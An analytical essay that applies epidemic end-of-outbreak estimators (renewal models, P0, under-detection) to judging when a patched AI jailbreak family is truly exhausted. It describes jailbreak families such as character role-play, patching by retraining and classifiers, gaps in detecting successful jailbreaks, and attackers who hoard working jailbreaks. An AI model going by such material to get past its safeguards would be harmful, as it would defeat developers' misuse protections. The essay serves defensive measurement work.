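# End-of-outbreak estimates applied to patched jailbreak techniques

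## What it means to declare a patched jailbreak family over

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block. A family is a group of jailbreaks that rest on the same idea, such as asking the model to speak as a fictional character who has no rules. Each idea can be worded in too many ways to list. When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can issue a patch, a change to the model, its filters or its product that should block the technique. Sometimes reports of the family then stop, and the developer would like to know whether it is finished or just not being reported.

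Epidemiologists face much the same problem at the end of an outbreak. They have methods that use the time since the last detected case to estimate the chance that there will be no more cases. Whether those methods work for jailbreaks depends a good deal on what "over" means.

### Patches, and how developers hear of jailbreaks

A case, by analogy with one infection, is one successful use of a jailbreak family on the patched system. Whoever counts cases has to decide beforehand what "successful" means, because a family that no longer yields anything dangerous may still yield borderline answers every day. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's post about one of its Claude models, separates jailbreaks by how much they unlock: minor ones reach only behaviour that the safeguards block out of caution, narrow harmful ones unlock a specific harmful behaviour, and universal ones unlock a whole class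 of harmful behaviour.

Developers patch jailbreaks in three main ways. One is to retrain the model to decline the request. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked example of how a developer might argue that its safeguards are good enough, describes a process called vulnerability patching, which retrains the model every 24 hours against the jailbreaks that have been found.

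Another way to patch a jailbreak is to add or improve a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Anthropic did this in June 2026, after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, a finding that led to US export controls and a temporary suspension of the model. Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. This is a strong result for one technique, but a block rate just above 99% still lets through nearly ten attempts in a thousand, though Anthropic adds that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

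The remaining option is to change the product around the model, such as who may use it or what happens to a suspicious request. For example, when Fable 5's classifiers block a request, it goes to a less capable model instead.

Developers learn of jailbreaks from their own traffic, from reports and from public posts. Anthropic analyses patterns of misuse after the fact. In June 2026 it also announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for security reports, where researchers can submit suspected jailbreaks, and a team to watch the main submission channels around the clock. A public site named Jailbreak Chat let people list jailbreak prompts and vote on them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used those votes to simulate which prompts people would try on a given day, on the assumption that users take whatever works and mostly come across the popular ones. In the simulated traffic, different prompts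 dominated at different times.

Each of these routes can miss cases. Reports will come from researchers who want recognition, but not from people who want to keep using the technique. Traffic monitoring can miss successful attempts because the same classifier may be used both to block attempts and to detect them. When it fails to recognise an attempt, the log may hold nothing to mark that conversation as a success. The detection probability is the chance that someone notices and records a case when it occurs, and for jailbreaks it could be lowest for the cases that matter.

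### The 42-day rule

An end-of-outbreak declaration is a health authority's public statement that transmission has stopped. It allows a government to lift controls and stand down response teams, so delay is expensive, but a premature declaration risks a resurgence.

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a fixed waiting period to decide when an Ebola outbreak is over. When it declared Nigeria's outbreak over, WHO (2014) explained that a country can do so after 42 days with no new cases. That is twice the maximum incubation period of 21 days, counted from infection to first symptoms. Anyone the last patient infected should fall ill within the first 21 days. The second 21 days are added in case one of those people fell ill and nobody noticed, since the people they infected should start to fall ill in that time.

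The reasoning is that health workers are unlikely to miss two generations of cases in a row. The rule doesn't specify how unlikely, and no single figure would fit every outbreak, because the chance depends on the share of cases they detect. Suppose a hidden chain consists of one case per generation, and health workers detect each case with the same probability. The chance of missing two in a row is 4% (0.2 × 0.2) if they detect 80% of cases and 36% (0.6 × 0.6) if they detect 40%. Both detection rates are realistic. *Estimation of end-of-outbreak probabilities* (Plank, Hart and colleagues, 2025) used 80% as the default for a 2018 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and 40% for Covid-19 in New Zealand in 2020.

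Besides detection, the risk depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes, and on how many people were infectious near the end. *When Do Epidemics End?* (Linton, Lovell-Read and colleagues, 2022) concludes that no fixed length of time can give the best date for a declaration. The alternative is to use the outbreak's own record to estimate an end-of-outbreak probability, the chance that no further cases will occur, and to declare the outbreak over when that probability passes a chosen threshold such as 95%.

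Even then, the authority has to say which definition of "over" it is using. Plank and colleagues use three. The strictest requires no new infections and no late reports of old ones. A slightly weaker one requires only no new infections. The loosest allows a few more people to fall ill, provided that the remaining chains of transmission die out on their own.

Uganda's 2026 Ebola outbreak shows how the choice of which patient starts the count can change the date an outbreak is declared over. Of its 20 confirmed cases, 15 were imported, meaning that the infection came from outside the outbreak under study, here from the DRC. The health ministry started its 42-day count on 16 June, when the last locally infected patient left hospital, and declared the outbreak over on 28 July, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Declares End of 2026 Ebola Outbreak* (2026). WHO did not join that declaration. It also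 counted 42 days, but from 16 July, when the last imported patient went home, as Musoke (2026) recounts in *Uganda Finally Gets Ebola Clearance From Who*, so its count ran to 27 August.

The ministry also questioned the rule itself, arguing that a fixed interval should not be the only test when investigators know where an outbreak came from, have reconstructed every chain of transmission and have found no unexplained infections. This is in effect a reasonable argument for calculating the risk instead of waiting. No further case appeared in the extra month, so the ministry seems to have been right about local transmission, but one good outcome does not show that the risk was small when it made the decision.

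A declaration is also limited to known chains of transmission. In January 2016, WHO's *Latest Ebola outbreak over in Liberia* (2016) announced that all known chains in West Africa had stopped, but also warned of more flare-ups. The two statements are consistent because the warning concerned new introductions.

### Four meanings of "exhausted"

Someone who calls a jailbreak family exhausted could be making any of these claims:

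1. The exact prompt fails on the patched system.
2. No variant of it works.
3. Nobody is using one that works.
4. Nobody will find one that works.

The developer can check the exact prompt immediately, and should run it many times because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. But the result is weak evidence about any other system, including the developer's next version, on which a prompt that fails today may well succeed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) covers 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 151 of them (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and another 215 never worked more than one time in ten on any. For the other 89% or so, the outcome depended on the model, the attempt or both.

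That no variant works is a much bigger claim, and here too testing gives better evidence than waiting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* includes a sensible procedure. When a jailbreak turns up, the developer edits it into several variations and gives them to the same number of red-team members, people whose job is to attack the system. This is challenge testing, deliberately trying to make a patched technique work again. Suppose 300 variants all fail. Linton and colleagues describe a "rule of three" for surveys that find no infection: if 300 samples are all clean, the true rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. But the rule requires a random sample. A vet can pick cattle at random from a herd, but nobody has a list of all the variants of a jailbreak to pick from, and the one that works may be one that no tester would think to write.

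A quiet period adds evidence that a patched jailbreak family is over only if attackers were still trying to use it. The developer can't tell from the silence alone whether attackers kept trying and failed or moved on to an easier family.

A quiet period bears most directly on whether anybody is using a working variant. If people were succeeding before, and the developer would probably have noticed if they had continued, then months without a case are real evidence that they have stopped. But someone may still have a working variant without using it. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models an attacker who has found a strong jailbreak and must choose between using it now and saving it for a later, more capable model, at the risk that it stops working in the meantime. An attacker who saves it produces no cases while they wait, however long that is.

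The claim that nobody will ever find a working variant goes well beyond what an end-of-outbreak declaration asserts, even for Ebola. Linton and colleagues distinguish elimination, a lasting absence of a disease from one place, from eradication, its absence from hosts everywhere. Health workers must keep watching for new introductions until the disease is eradicated. Claiming that nobody will find a working jailbreak implies that the developer can stop watching, and that claim has little support. Anthropic thinks making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is probably impossible. The talk *State of Jailbreaks*, which draws on two years of attacking deployed safeguards, describes certain models' safeguards as improving but all of them as still vulnerable.

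These judgements are about whole models, and a single family could be exhausted while others still yield new jailbreaks. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) reviews a similar, long-running dispute among security researchers over whether an ordinary program's stock of undiscovered flaws is finite and shrinking or effectively inexhaustible. A quiet period could count as evidence for "nobody will find one" only with an independent estimate of how often people rediscover the idea and how hard they are looking.

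### What has to hold for the calculation to carry over

No published work appears to have applied an end-of-outbreak estimator to jailbreaks. Adapting one requires combining separate research on epidemics, software flaws and attacks on AI models.

*Agent Smith* (2024) uses epidemic equations to model a jailbreak that spreads between AI agents, but not to decide when the spread has ended. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) is more closely related to declaring a jailbreak family over. It deals with the chance that a system still has kinds of failure that testers have not seen, and compares its own method with a classical one, the Good–Turing estimator. That estimator divides the number of failure types that have appeared exactly once by the number of tests. If 1,000 test sessions turn up 12 such types, the estimated chance that the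 next session reveals a new one is 1.2%. *STADS* (2018) had already applied the same estimator to software testing, borrowing from ecologists who estimate how many species they have yet to see.

Both methods divide by a known number of tests. A developer waiting for reports knows only how many days have passed, and there might have been ten thousand attempts on the patched system in that time or none. The epidemiological calculation relies on two assumptions to convert days into a probability.

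In an outbreak, each local case is caused by an earlier one, and the time between the two, called the generation interval, has a practical upper limit. After a long enough period without new cases, the old cases can no longer be causing new ones. Jailbreaks spread in a somewhat similar way when people copy a prompt from a public site and its popularity then fades. But there is no biological limit on how long someone can keep a prompt in a file. Someone can also discover a working jailbreak from the family independently, which is the counterpart of an imported case because it doesn't come from an earlier local one. Plank and colleagues assume in all their estimates that no more imported infections will arrive. This is defensible for a country with closed borders or strict quarantine, but for a jailbreak family it could exclude the main way the family comes back.

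The other assumption concerns how reliably cases are detected, and even Ebola gives some cause for worry here. In October 2026, less than two months after WHO's declaration, Kenya confirmed the disease in a man who had travelled from the DRC and spent less than 24 hours in Uganda on the way. Screeners at Entebbe airport had found his temperature normal, according to Xinhua's *Uganda remains Ebola-free after confirmed case passes through country* (2026). Two weeks later, Nigeria confirmed the disease in a woman who had also passed through Uganda, without symptoms, according to allAfrica's *Uganda Says No Active Ebola Cases After Nigeria Confirms Infection* (2026). Neither case shows that the virus was spreading in Uganda again, as the ministry could fairly point out, but both were diagnosed by another country after the traveller had left. People with Ebola do usually end up in a hospital,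 whereas someone with a working jailbreak has no symptoms to reveal it and often has good reason to keep quiet.

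## How epidemiologists calculate the chance that an outbreak has ended

Most end-of-outbreak estimates begin with a forecast of how many people will fall ill tomorrow. The forecast depends on how many people fell ill recently, when they fell ill, and how many others each patient tends to infect. Old cases drop out of the forecast. If the forecast for tomorrow and every later day is close to zero, the outbreak is probably over.

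### The renewal model

The standard forecast comes from the renewal model, in which earlier cases cause each day's new ones. Its inputs are the daily case counts, the reproduction number R, and a set of weights for the generation interval. The first weight, w₁, is the share of a patient's onward infections that happen one day after the patient was infected, w₂ is the share that happen after two days, and so on. The weights add up to 1.

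Expected cases today = R × (w₁ × cases one day ago + w₂ × cases two days ago + …)

The sum in brackets is the total infectiousness of past cases on that day. Health workers rarely know when someone was infected, so modellers usually take the weights from the serial interval, which is the time between the first symptoms of a patient and those of someone they infected.

In a small example, the last four cases of an outbreak all occurred on the same day, and earlier cases occurred too long ago to affect the prediction. The weights for the next three days are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and R is 2. The model predicts 2 × 4 × 0.2 = 1.6 cases on the first day. If no cases occur that day, it predicts 4 on the second day, and if none occur then either, 2.4 on the third. The total is 8 because the four patients are expected to infect two people each, on average.

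The actual count will vary around the forecast. The basic model uses a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events. If the mean is m, the chance of a zero count is exp(−m), or 2.718… raised to the power −m. The first day therefore has a 20% chance of a zero count, the second about 2% and the third about 9%.

### From the forecast to P0

P0 is the probability of no new infections from now on. To get it, multiply together the chances that each future day will be empty. It might seem necessary to follow whole chains of transmission, since new patients would infect others in turn. But a single new case already means that the outbreak isn't over, so the calculation only has to cover people whom the known patients infect directly. Multiplying exponentials adds up their exponents, which leaves a short formula:

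P0 = exp(−R × γ)

Here γ (gamma) is the infectiousness remaining in past cases. Each case contributes the share of its weights that falls on future days. This share falls from 1 on the day the case occurs to 0 once the last day with any weight has passed. *Using real-time modelling to inform the 2017 Ebola outbreak response* (Thompson, Hart and colleagues, 2024) derives the formula this way. R × γ is the expected number of further infections caused directly by known cases, and it must fall to about 0.05 for P0 to reach 95%.

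In the example, γ starts at 4 and falls as the empty days go by.

| Empty days so far | γ | P0 if R = 2 | P0 if R = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.0003 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first day without cases changes the estimate little, because only a fifth of the onward infections were expected that day. The second changes it more, because half were expected then. The strength of the evidence from each day without cases depends on how many cases were expected that day, which a simple count of days doesn't take into account.

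P0 reaches exactly 1 only because the weights stop after three days. Real intervals have long tails that modellers have to cut off somewhere. Plank and colleagues used 15 days for Covid-19 and 50 for Ebola. The choice matters a lot. If a tenth of the weight moves from the third day to the sixtieth, and R = 2, the estimate stays at 0.45 from the third empty day until the sixtieth has passed. Something like this happens with Ebola, because the virus can survive in semen long after a patient recovers. Linton and colleagues describe how Lee and Nishiura (2019) combined the intervals for sexual and other transmission. Where sexual transmission made up a substantial share, the authority had to wait a long time to declare the outbreak over with confidence. A saved jailbreak prompt would have the same effect on γ.

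### Estimating R

Nobody knows R exactly, and towards the end of an outbreak there are few cases from which to estimate it. Thompson and colleagues estimate it from the period before a response team arrives. The result is a range of plausible values in the form of a gamma distribution, which has two parameters. The first, α, is one plus the number of locally caused cases in the period, and the second, β, is the total infectiousness that produced them. Averaging P0 over the whole range gives another short formula:

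P0 = (β / (β + γ))^α

If α is 4 and β is 2, the mean value of R is 2, as in the table. After two empty days, the formula gives 0.15, whereas the table gives 0.09 for an R of exactly 2. Uncertainty about R raises the estimate because P0 falls exponentially as R rises. The chance that R is low therefore raises P0 by more than the chance that it is high reduces it, and the average is never below the figure for the mean. A cautious authority can instead use a value of R near the top of the range, as Thompson and colleagues suggest. The 95th percentile here is about 3.9, which lowers P0 to 0.01.

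Parag, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), in *An exact method for quantifying the reliability of end-of-epidemic declarations*, estimate R from a moving window of recent days instead. They calculate the chance of no new cases on each future day as (β / (β + Λ))^α, where Λ (lambda) is the infectiousness of past cases on that day, and then multiply these chances together. As the window moves forward, it gradually fills with the empty days that the calculation assumes, so they recalculate α and β and the estimate of R changes. Including these assumed days isn't circular, because the second day's chance matters only if the first day was empty. If the window is long enough that no data drop out of it, the product equals Thompson and colleagues' formula.

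The method is exact in that it adds no approximation to the model, but the model and the serial interval still have to be right. Parag and colleagues prove that their estimate approaches the true probability as the number of cases grows, but there are few new cases at the end of an outbreak. They therefore also tested it on sets of 1,000 simulated epidemics, with serial intervals taken from Covid-19, MERS, Marburg virus and measles. The dates on which the estimate reached 95% were generally close to the correct ones, with larger errors for diseases whose serial intervals vary widely. They recommend long windows, because a short window with no new cases contains little information about R.

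The period used to estimate R affects what the probability means. An R from before the response began gives the probability if the measures stopped today, while an R from the latest weeks, with the measures in force, gives the probability if they continued. The two columns of the table could be these two estimates for the same outbreak, and after two empty days they differ by a factor of six.

### Who infected whom

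An older method works from individual patients instead of daily totals. Nishiura, Miyamatsu and Mizumoto (2016) proposed it in *Objective Determination of End of MERS Outbreak, South Korea, 2015*, partly because they saw no theoretical justification for the WHO rule's use of the incubation period or for doubling it. They wanted the decision to depend on the risk of at least one more case, and used a threshold of 5%.

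For each patient, the method uses the distribution of serial intervals (the time between a patient falling ill and someone they infected falling ill) to calculate F, the chance that any one person the patient infected has already fallen ill. If the patient infects two people in total, the chance that both have already fallen ill is F × F, and for y people it is F^y. Because y is unknown, the method averages F^y over all possible values of y. It then multiplies the averages for all the patients to get the chance that the outbreak has ended.

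If the number of people each patient infects follows a Poisson distribution, this gives exactly the same answer as exp(−R × γ). The methods give different answers when a few patients cause most of the infections, which epidemiologists call superspreading. Modellers usually describe superspreading with a negative binomial distribution, which has an extra parameter, k. The smaller k is, the larger the share of infections caused by a few people.

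With superspreading, the number of people that a patient has already infected is evidence about how many more there will be. Someone who has infected ten others probably has many contacts or is unusually infectious. Bradbury, Hart and colleagues (2023), in *Exact calculation of end-of-outbreak probabilities using contact tracing data*, point out that Nishiura's method leaves this evidence out and so gives only an approximation. Their own method uses contact tracing to count the people each patient has infected so far. If that number is a, the chance that the patient causes no more cases is

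(1 − c × (1 − F))^(k + a), where c = R / (R + k)

The two methods can give very different estimates. None of the four patients in the table has infected anybody after two days without new cases. With R = 2 and k = 0.5, Nishiura's method puts the chance that the outbreak is over at 21%, and the contact-tracing method puts it at 58%. Nishiura's method gives a lower figure because it still allows for the possibility that these patients are superspreaders whose contacts have mostly fallen ill already, although the record shows no such contacts. Using contact-tracing data can also lower the estimate. On the same day, a patient who had infected three people would have only a 38% chance of causing no more cases, compared with 87% for one who had infected nobody.

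Linton and colleagues write that more superspreading lengthens the wait before a confident declaration, while Plank and colleagues find that it raises the end-of-outbreak probability. Bradbury's formula may explain the disagreement, because it allows either effect. Once little infectiousness is left, a patient who has already infected more than R people is a greater risk than the Poisson model implies, and one who has infected fewer is a smaller risk. With strong superspreading, most patients infect nobody, so the wait is probably shorter in most cases. Plank and colleagues sensibly warn that an outbreak that does survive could then grow very fast, so the authority may want a stricter threshold.

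Contact tracers often can't reconstruct every link. In *Optimizing the timing of an end-of-outbreak declaration*, Hart, Buckingham and colleagues (2024) therefore average over the possible sets of who infected whom. All but the smallest outbreaks have too many sets to list, so the researchers sample them with a technique called Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The computer starts with one possible set of links, proposes a new infector for a randomly chosen patient, and accepts or rejects the change according to how well the new set fits the dates of the cases. It repeats this ten million times. The researchers discard the first two million steps, keep one in every thousand of the rest, and apply Bradbury's formula to each of the 8,000 sets that remain. The average is the estimate, and the spread shows how much the missing links matter. In the two Ebola outbreaks they studied, the missing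 links made only a few days' difference to the declaration date.

### Cases that nobody reported

All the calculations so far assume that the case record is complete, which is a serious weakness because the cases most likely to restart an outbreak are the ones nobody knows about. Hart and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Bradbury's and Nishiura's all ignore missed cases and late reports.

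Plank and colleagues built a model that includes them. The model has two hidden quantities, the true number of infections each day and the current value of R, and links them to the daily number of reports, which is all the authority can see. It assigns each infected person a date on which a report would arrive and a fixed probability that it arrives at all. R can drift from day to day and drop quickly when control measures begin.

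A program then creates 100,000 possible histories of the outbreak. For each day, it compares them with the actual number of reports and draws a new set of 100,000 from the old one, favouring the histories that predicted that number well. Histories with many hidden infections tend to be dropped during a quiet period, because some of those infections should have led to reports. Plank and colleagues calculate P0 for each remaining history and take the average.

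The higher the detection probability, the faster a period without reports makes histories with continuing infections unlikely. Suppose five infected people in one such history reached their reporting date last week. If health workers detect 40% of infections, the expected number of reports is two, and the chance of seeing none is exp(−2), or 14%. A week without reports therefore makes that history much less likely. In *Extensive cryptic circulation sustains mpox among men who have sex with men*, however, Lewnard, Paredes and colleagues (2026) tested stored swabs from a group of patients in Los Angeles and estimated that doctors had diagnosed only about one mpox infection in 33. At that rate, the same five people would produce no reports 86% of the time, so a week without reports would be almost no evidence against that history.

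*Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* (Ogi-Gittins, Polonsky and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to estimate unreported cases. The method first scales up the reported numbers, so that ten reports at 50% detection become twenty cases. It then randomly revises each week's total in turn, keeping it consistent with the reports and the other weeks, and recalculates P0 as the totals change. Like Plank's model, it allows one unreported patient to infect another, which some earlier methods did not. When the detection probability is unknown, the researchers run the calculation for several values and weight each result by how plausible that value is. This probably reflects the uncertainty better when the detection probability is largely a guess, but the weights are then guesses too.

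### Three probabilities for three meanings of "over"

Plank and colleagues calculate a separate probability for each of their definitions. P0, the probability of no new infections, has the same formula as before, except that γ now accounts for hidden infections and differences in infectiousness between people.

P00 is the probability that P0's condition holds and no old infections are reported late. It equals P0 multiplied by the chance of no late reports, so it can never be higher than P0. If two infected people have yet to reach their reporting date and each has a 50% chance of detection, the expected number of late reports is one, and the extra factor is exp(−1), or 0.37. P00 and P0 are nearly equal when reports arrive quickly compared with the generation interval, because anyone who could still infect others has usually already been reported.

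The probability of ultimate extinction is the chance that the remaining chains of transmission die out on their own. Its formula is

exp(−(1 − q) × R × γ)

where q is the chance that an outbreak starting from one newly infected person dies out. The value of q depends on R and on the amount of superspreading. *Effects of individual variation and seasonal vaccination on disease risks* gives the equation for 1 − q, the chance that such an outbreak takes off:

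1 − q = 1 − (1 + R × (1 − q) / k)^(−k)

With R = 2 and no superspreading, q is about 0.20. In the example, after two days without cases, the probability of ultimate extinction is 0.15, compared with a P0 of 0.09.

With R = 0.5, this probability is 1 from the day the four patients fell ill. Any outbreak with R below 1 eventually dies out, so this definition counts it as already over, even though the four patients would lead to another four cases on average. That may be acceptable to an authority that mainly fears a large epidemic, but it would be a poor standard for a jailbreak family if even one more success could do serious harm.

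### Two proofs about faulty records

Parag and colleagues first prove that an authority will declare an outbreak over too early if it takes a record with missing cases at face value. This is easiest to see when R is known. If health workers record only two of the four cases in the example, γ is half what it should be, and the estimate after two empty days is 0.30 instead of 0.09. Missing half the cases always turns the true P0 into its square root, so a true probability of 90% looks like 95%, enough to pass a common threshold for declaring an outbreak over.

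When R has to be estimated and health workers miss a constant share of cases, the estimate stays about right because the recorded numbers of new infections and of the patients who caused them fall in proportion. The fraction in the formula (β / (β + Λ))^α also barely changes. But α depends on the number of recorded cases, so it is too small. Because the fraction is below 1, a smaller α brings the result closer to 1.

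Parag and colleagues present this as true of any random under-reporting, whether constant or changing. However, their proof assumes that the fraction of cases reported stays roughly the same, and a sudden improvement in reporting can violate that assumption. For example, an outbreak might have ten cases a day for four days, with each patient infecting one person the next day, so that R is 1. Health workers record one case on each of the first three days and all ten on the last. In their records, three patients have caused twelve cases, so R appears to be 4. Because the most recent cases are all recorded, nothing offsets this overestimate, and the declaration will come too late. A developer that increases its monitoring after discovering a jailbreak could produce a similar record.

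The second result is that treating imported cases as local delays the declaration that an outbreak is over. It wrongly counts local patients as the source of the imported infections, which makes R look too high. Imported patients can still infect others, so their infectiousness belongs in the calculation either way. If half the cases behind an estimate of R = 2 were imported, the correct value is 1, and after two days without new cases P0 should be 0.30, not 0.09.

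Both kinds of error can also shift the start of the quiet period. If nobody detects the true last case, the count begins too soon, and an imported case that causes no further infections can restart it unnecessarily. Parag and colleagues expect infections without symptoms and delayed reports to act like missed cases and lead to early declarations. They expect wrong diagnoses to delay declarations by adding cases that never happened.

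Neither proof gives the size of the error, and Parag and colleagues treat the two problems separately. A jailbreak family would surely have both problems, and the errors may partly cancel out, but there is no general reason to expect this.

### What the estimates assume about the future

Plank and colleagues calculate all three probabilities by assuming that the authority lifts its control measures that day and R returns to its value in the 14 days before the measures began. This assumption is reasonable for an authority deciding whether to send its response team home, though it may be too pessimistic if people remain careful afterwards and is too optimistic if R rises above its old level. A developer that intends to leave its patch in place faces a different decision and would need an R that describes the patched system.

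Plank and colleagues also assume that no more infections will be imported. In the example, P0 is 1 after three empty days, and it would still be 1 if an infected traveller were due to land on the fourth, because γ contains only what past cases have left. The risk of a new arrival does not decline as old cases age, so waiting longer doesn't help.

The other methods have the same limit. Nishiura and colleagues explicitly exclude new introductions, whether from travellers or from animals, and Parag and colleagues define the end of an epidemic as the absence of future local cases. Their proof about imported cases covers only errors in the past record. A declaration can therefore come too late if the authority mistakes past imported cases for local ones, or too early because the formula leaves out future arrivals. Declaring the end too early is the more dangerous error for a jailbreak family that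 people can discover independently.

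## How end-of-outbreak estimates have fared in real outbreaks

Researchers have applied estimators to several finished outbreaks to see when the authorities could have declared them over. Most of the dates are close to the official ones or a few weeks earlier. But an outbreak that did end is a weak test of an estimate that it had probably ended. The failures, with Ebola in West Africa and polio in Nigeria, are more informative because researchers can work out which assumption was wrong.

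### Outbreaks that did end

| Outbreak | Study | Risk of further cases | Date reached | Official date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERS, South Korea, 2015 | Nishiura and colleagues | 5% | 21 July | 2 August (earliest under the WHO rule) |
| Covid-19, New Zealand, 2020 | Plank and colleagues | 5% | 30 May to 6 June | 8 June |
| Ebola, Équateur Province (DRC), 2018 | Plank and colleagues | 5% | 22 to 30 July | 24 July |
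| The same outbreak | Ogi-Gittins and colleagues | 5% | 23 July to 27 August | 24 July |
| Ebola, Likati (DRC), 2017 | Hart and colleagues | 1% | 20 June | 2 July |
| Ebola, Équateur Province (DRC), 2020 | Hart and colleagues | 1% | 26 October | 18 November |

South Korea's outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease, suited the method because it spread mainly in hospitals, where investigators could follow it. *Transmission characteristics of MERS and SARS in the healthcare setting* reports that there were 186 cases and that investigators established 168 of the 185 links between patients. The WHO rule required 28 days without a case, twice the longest incubation period for MERS of 14 days. Doctors diagnosed the last patient on 4 July, so the rule allowed the outbreak to be declared over on 2 August at the earliest, although the government had planned to announce the end on 27 July. Nishiura and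 colleagues found that the risk of another case had fallen below 5% by 21 July and below 1% by 23 July. Any threshold from 10% to 0.5% gave a date between 21 and 24 July.

Nishiura and colleagues say they left out missed cases because contact tracers followed every possible contact late in the outbreak. They add that accounting for such cases would delay a declaration considerably. Parag and colleagues ran their own method on resampled versions of the Korean data and got a slightly earlier date than Nishiura's. Both dates were more than a week earlier than the one given by the WHO rule.

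In Plank and colleagues' main analysis of New Zealand's 2020 Covid-19 outbreak, the estimated probability that the outbreak had ended climbed in early May. It fell sharply when new cases appeared on 14 and 15 May, and again when the last case was reported on 22 May. It then rose from about 30% to reach 95% on 6 June, two days before the government declared elimination and lifted its controls.

The 6 June date assumes that health workers detected 40% of infections. The date would be 3 June if they detected 70%, and 1 June if they detected all of them. Lowering the detection probability from 1 to 0.4 therefore delays the date by only five days. Detecting 40% means that there were 2.5 times as many infections as reports, but under lockdown each infection caused only 0.4 to 0.5 new ones, so infections fell 2.5-fold in little more than one generation, which for Covid-19 was about five days. A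 short extra wait can make up for many missed cases, provided that they are declining along with the recorded ones.

Two other assumptions moved the date by about as much. It was 30 May with strong superspreading. Slower reporting also made it earlier, because reports then reflected older infections, and infections, which were already falling, had longer to keep falling since. A different model, run during the outbreak, gave 1 June under optimistic assumptions about detection and 13 June under pessimistic ones, which would mean the government acted five days too soon.

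For Ebola, the detection probability can matter much more. The 2018 outbreak in Équateur Province had 54 recorded cases, the last of them on 2 June. Ogi-Gittins and colleagues recalculated the risk at the start of each week. It fell below 5% on 23 July if health workers had detected every case, on 6 August if they had detected 80%, and on 27 August if they had detected half. Plank and colleagues used detection probabilities from 80% to 100% and got dates from 22 to 30 July. Thompson and colleagues had earlier got 9 to 21 July, using a different serial interval and a cruder way of adding unreported cases. The three teams shared some authors and used the same case record, but the dates they estimated for the risk falling below 5% were up to seven weeks apart.

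Part of the gap between the two later studies may come from the long tail of the generation interval, which Plank and colleagues cut off at 50 days and Ogi-Gittins and colleagues did not. Both used an average interval of 15.3 days, and with the spread they assumed, about 0.5% of onward infections would come after day 50. For ten patients with an R of 2.8, who would cause 28 infections, that is 0.14 infections after day 50, nearly three times the 0.05 that a 95% estimate allows. The tail also makes the choice of threshold matter more than it did in South Korea. With perfect detection, lowering the accepted risk from 5% to 1% makes Ogi-Gittins and colleagues' date two weeks later.

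Hart and colleagues concluded that the authorities could have declared the end of two other Ebola outbreaks sooner, one with eight cases in Likati and one with 130 in Équateur Province. They estimated the risk of further cases on the official end dates at 0.12% and 0.01%, respectively. Accepting a 1% risk would have allowed declarations 12 and 23 days earlier.

Djaafara, Imai and colleagues (*A Quantitative Framework for Defining the End of an Infectious Disease Outbreak*, 2020) reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same 42-day rule. They simulated Ebola outbreaks based on the West African epidemic, added undetected cases after the last known patient fell ill, and ran each outbreak forward 300 days to see whether more cases occurred. In most scenarios, confidence that the outbreak was over after 42 days was below 46%. With an R of 0.6 during the decline and no superspreading, confidence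 reached 95% about 72 days after the last patient's first symptoms if every earlier patient was perfectly isolated, and after about 107 days if none was.

The disagreement probably comes more from the inputs than from the methods. Hart and colleagues assumed a complete case record and strong superspreading, the second of which usually shortens the wait. Djaafara and colleagues assumed neither in their most cautious scenarios. They also found that their results were very sensitive to R, which is hardest to estimate when cases are few. They proposed a preliminary declaration 63 days after the last patient's first symptoms, followed by 90 days of closer surveillance. This is sensible, since changing an assumption can move the estimate by weeks.

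Uganda's 2026 Ebola outbreak shows how much estimates of R depend on telling imported cases from local ones. The five people who caught the virus locally were all contacts or health workers linked to the 15 imported cases, according to Xinhua's *WHO, Africa CDC declare end of Ebola outbreak in Uganda* (2026). The 20 patients therefore infected an average of 0.25 others each, which gives an R of 0.25. Counting the imported cases as local would have attributed 19 infections to those 20 patients and put R at 0.95.

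News reports gave different dates for the start of Uganda's quiet period. allAfrica's *Uganda Announces End of Ebola Outbreak, Yet Regional Risks Remain* (2026) gives 16 July, the date WHO used, as the day the last patient left care, whereas The Jerusalem Post's *Uganda declares end to Ebola outbreak short of waiting period guidelines* gives 22 June. The declaration seems to have held.

### Why these outbreaks can't test the 95%

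An estimator is well calibrated if, when it gives outbreaks a 95% chance of being over, 95% of them are. The five outbreaks in the table are too few to show this. If the true chance was 95% each time, all five would end without further cases 77% of the time. If it was only 80%, all five would still do so 33% of the time, so five successes barely distinguish a well-calibrated estimator from one that is wrong four times as often.

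By the rule of three, it would take about 60 declarations at the 95% mark, with no reversals, to show with confidence that fewer than 5% fail. *Resurgence of Ebola virus in 2021 in Guinea suggests a new paradigm* (Keita, Koundouno et al., 2021) counts at least 30 Ebola outbreaks since the late 1970s, and even all of them together would be too few for this test.

The estimates are also hard to check against real outcomes. Plank and colleagues calculate the chance of no more infections if controls end on a given day. But New Zealand kept its controls until 8 June, and the response team in Équateur Province stayed until 24 July, so nobody can know what would have happened if they had stopped on the earlier dates. Plank and colleagues also assume no more imported infections, so the virus returning from abroad wouldn't count against their estimate. They describe New Zealand's elimination of Covid-19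 as temporary.

Researchers can simulate as many outbreaks as they want, but simulations mostly check the mathematics. Parag and colleagues generated their test epidemics from the same renewal model that their estimator uses, and compared its dates with those it would have given if R were known exactly. Hart and colleagues went a little further by making the last case in some simulated outbreaks an imported one that their method treated as local. The estimates hardly changed, but the simulated viruses still behaved as the model assumed in every other way.

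### Ebola virus in survivors

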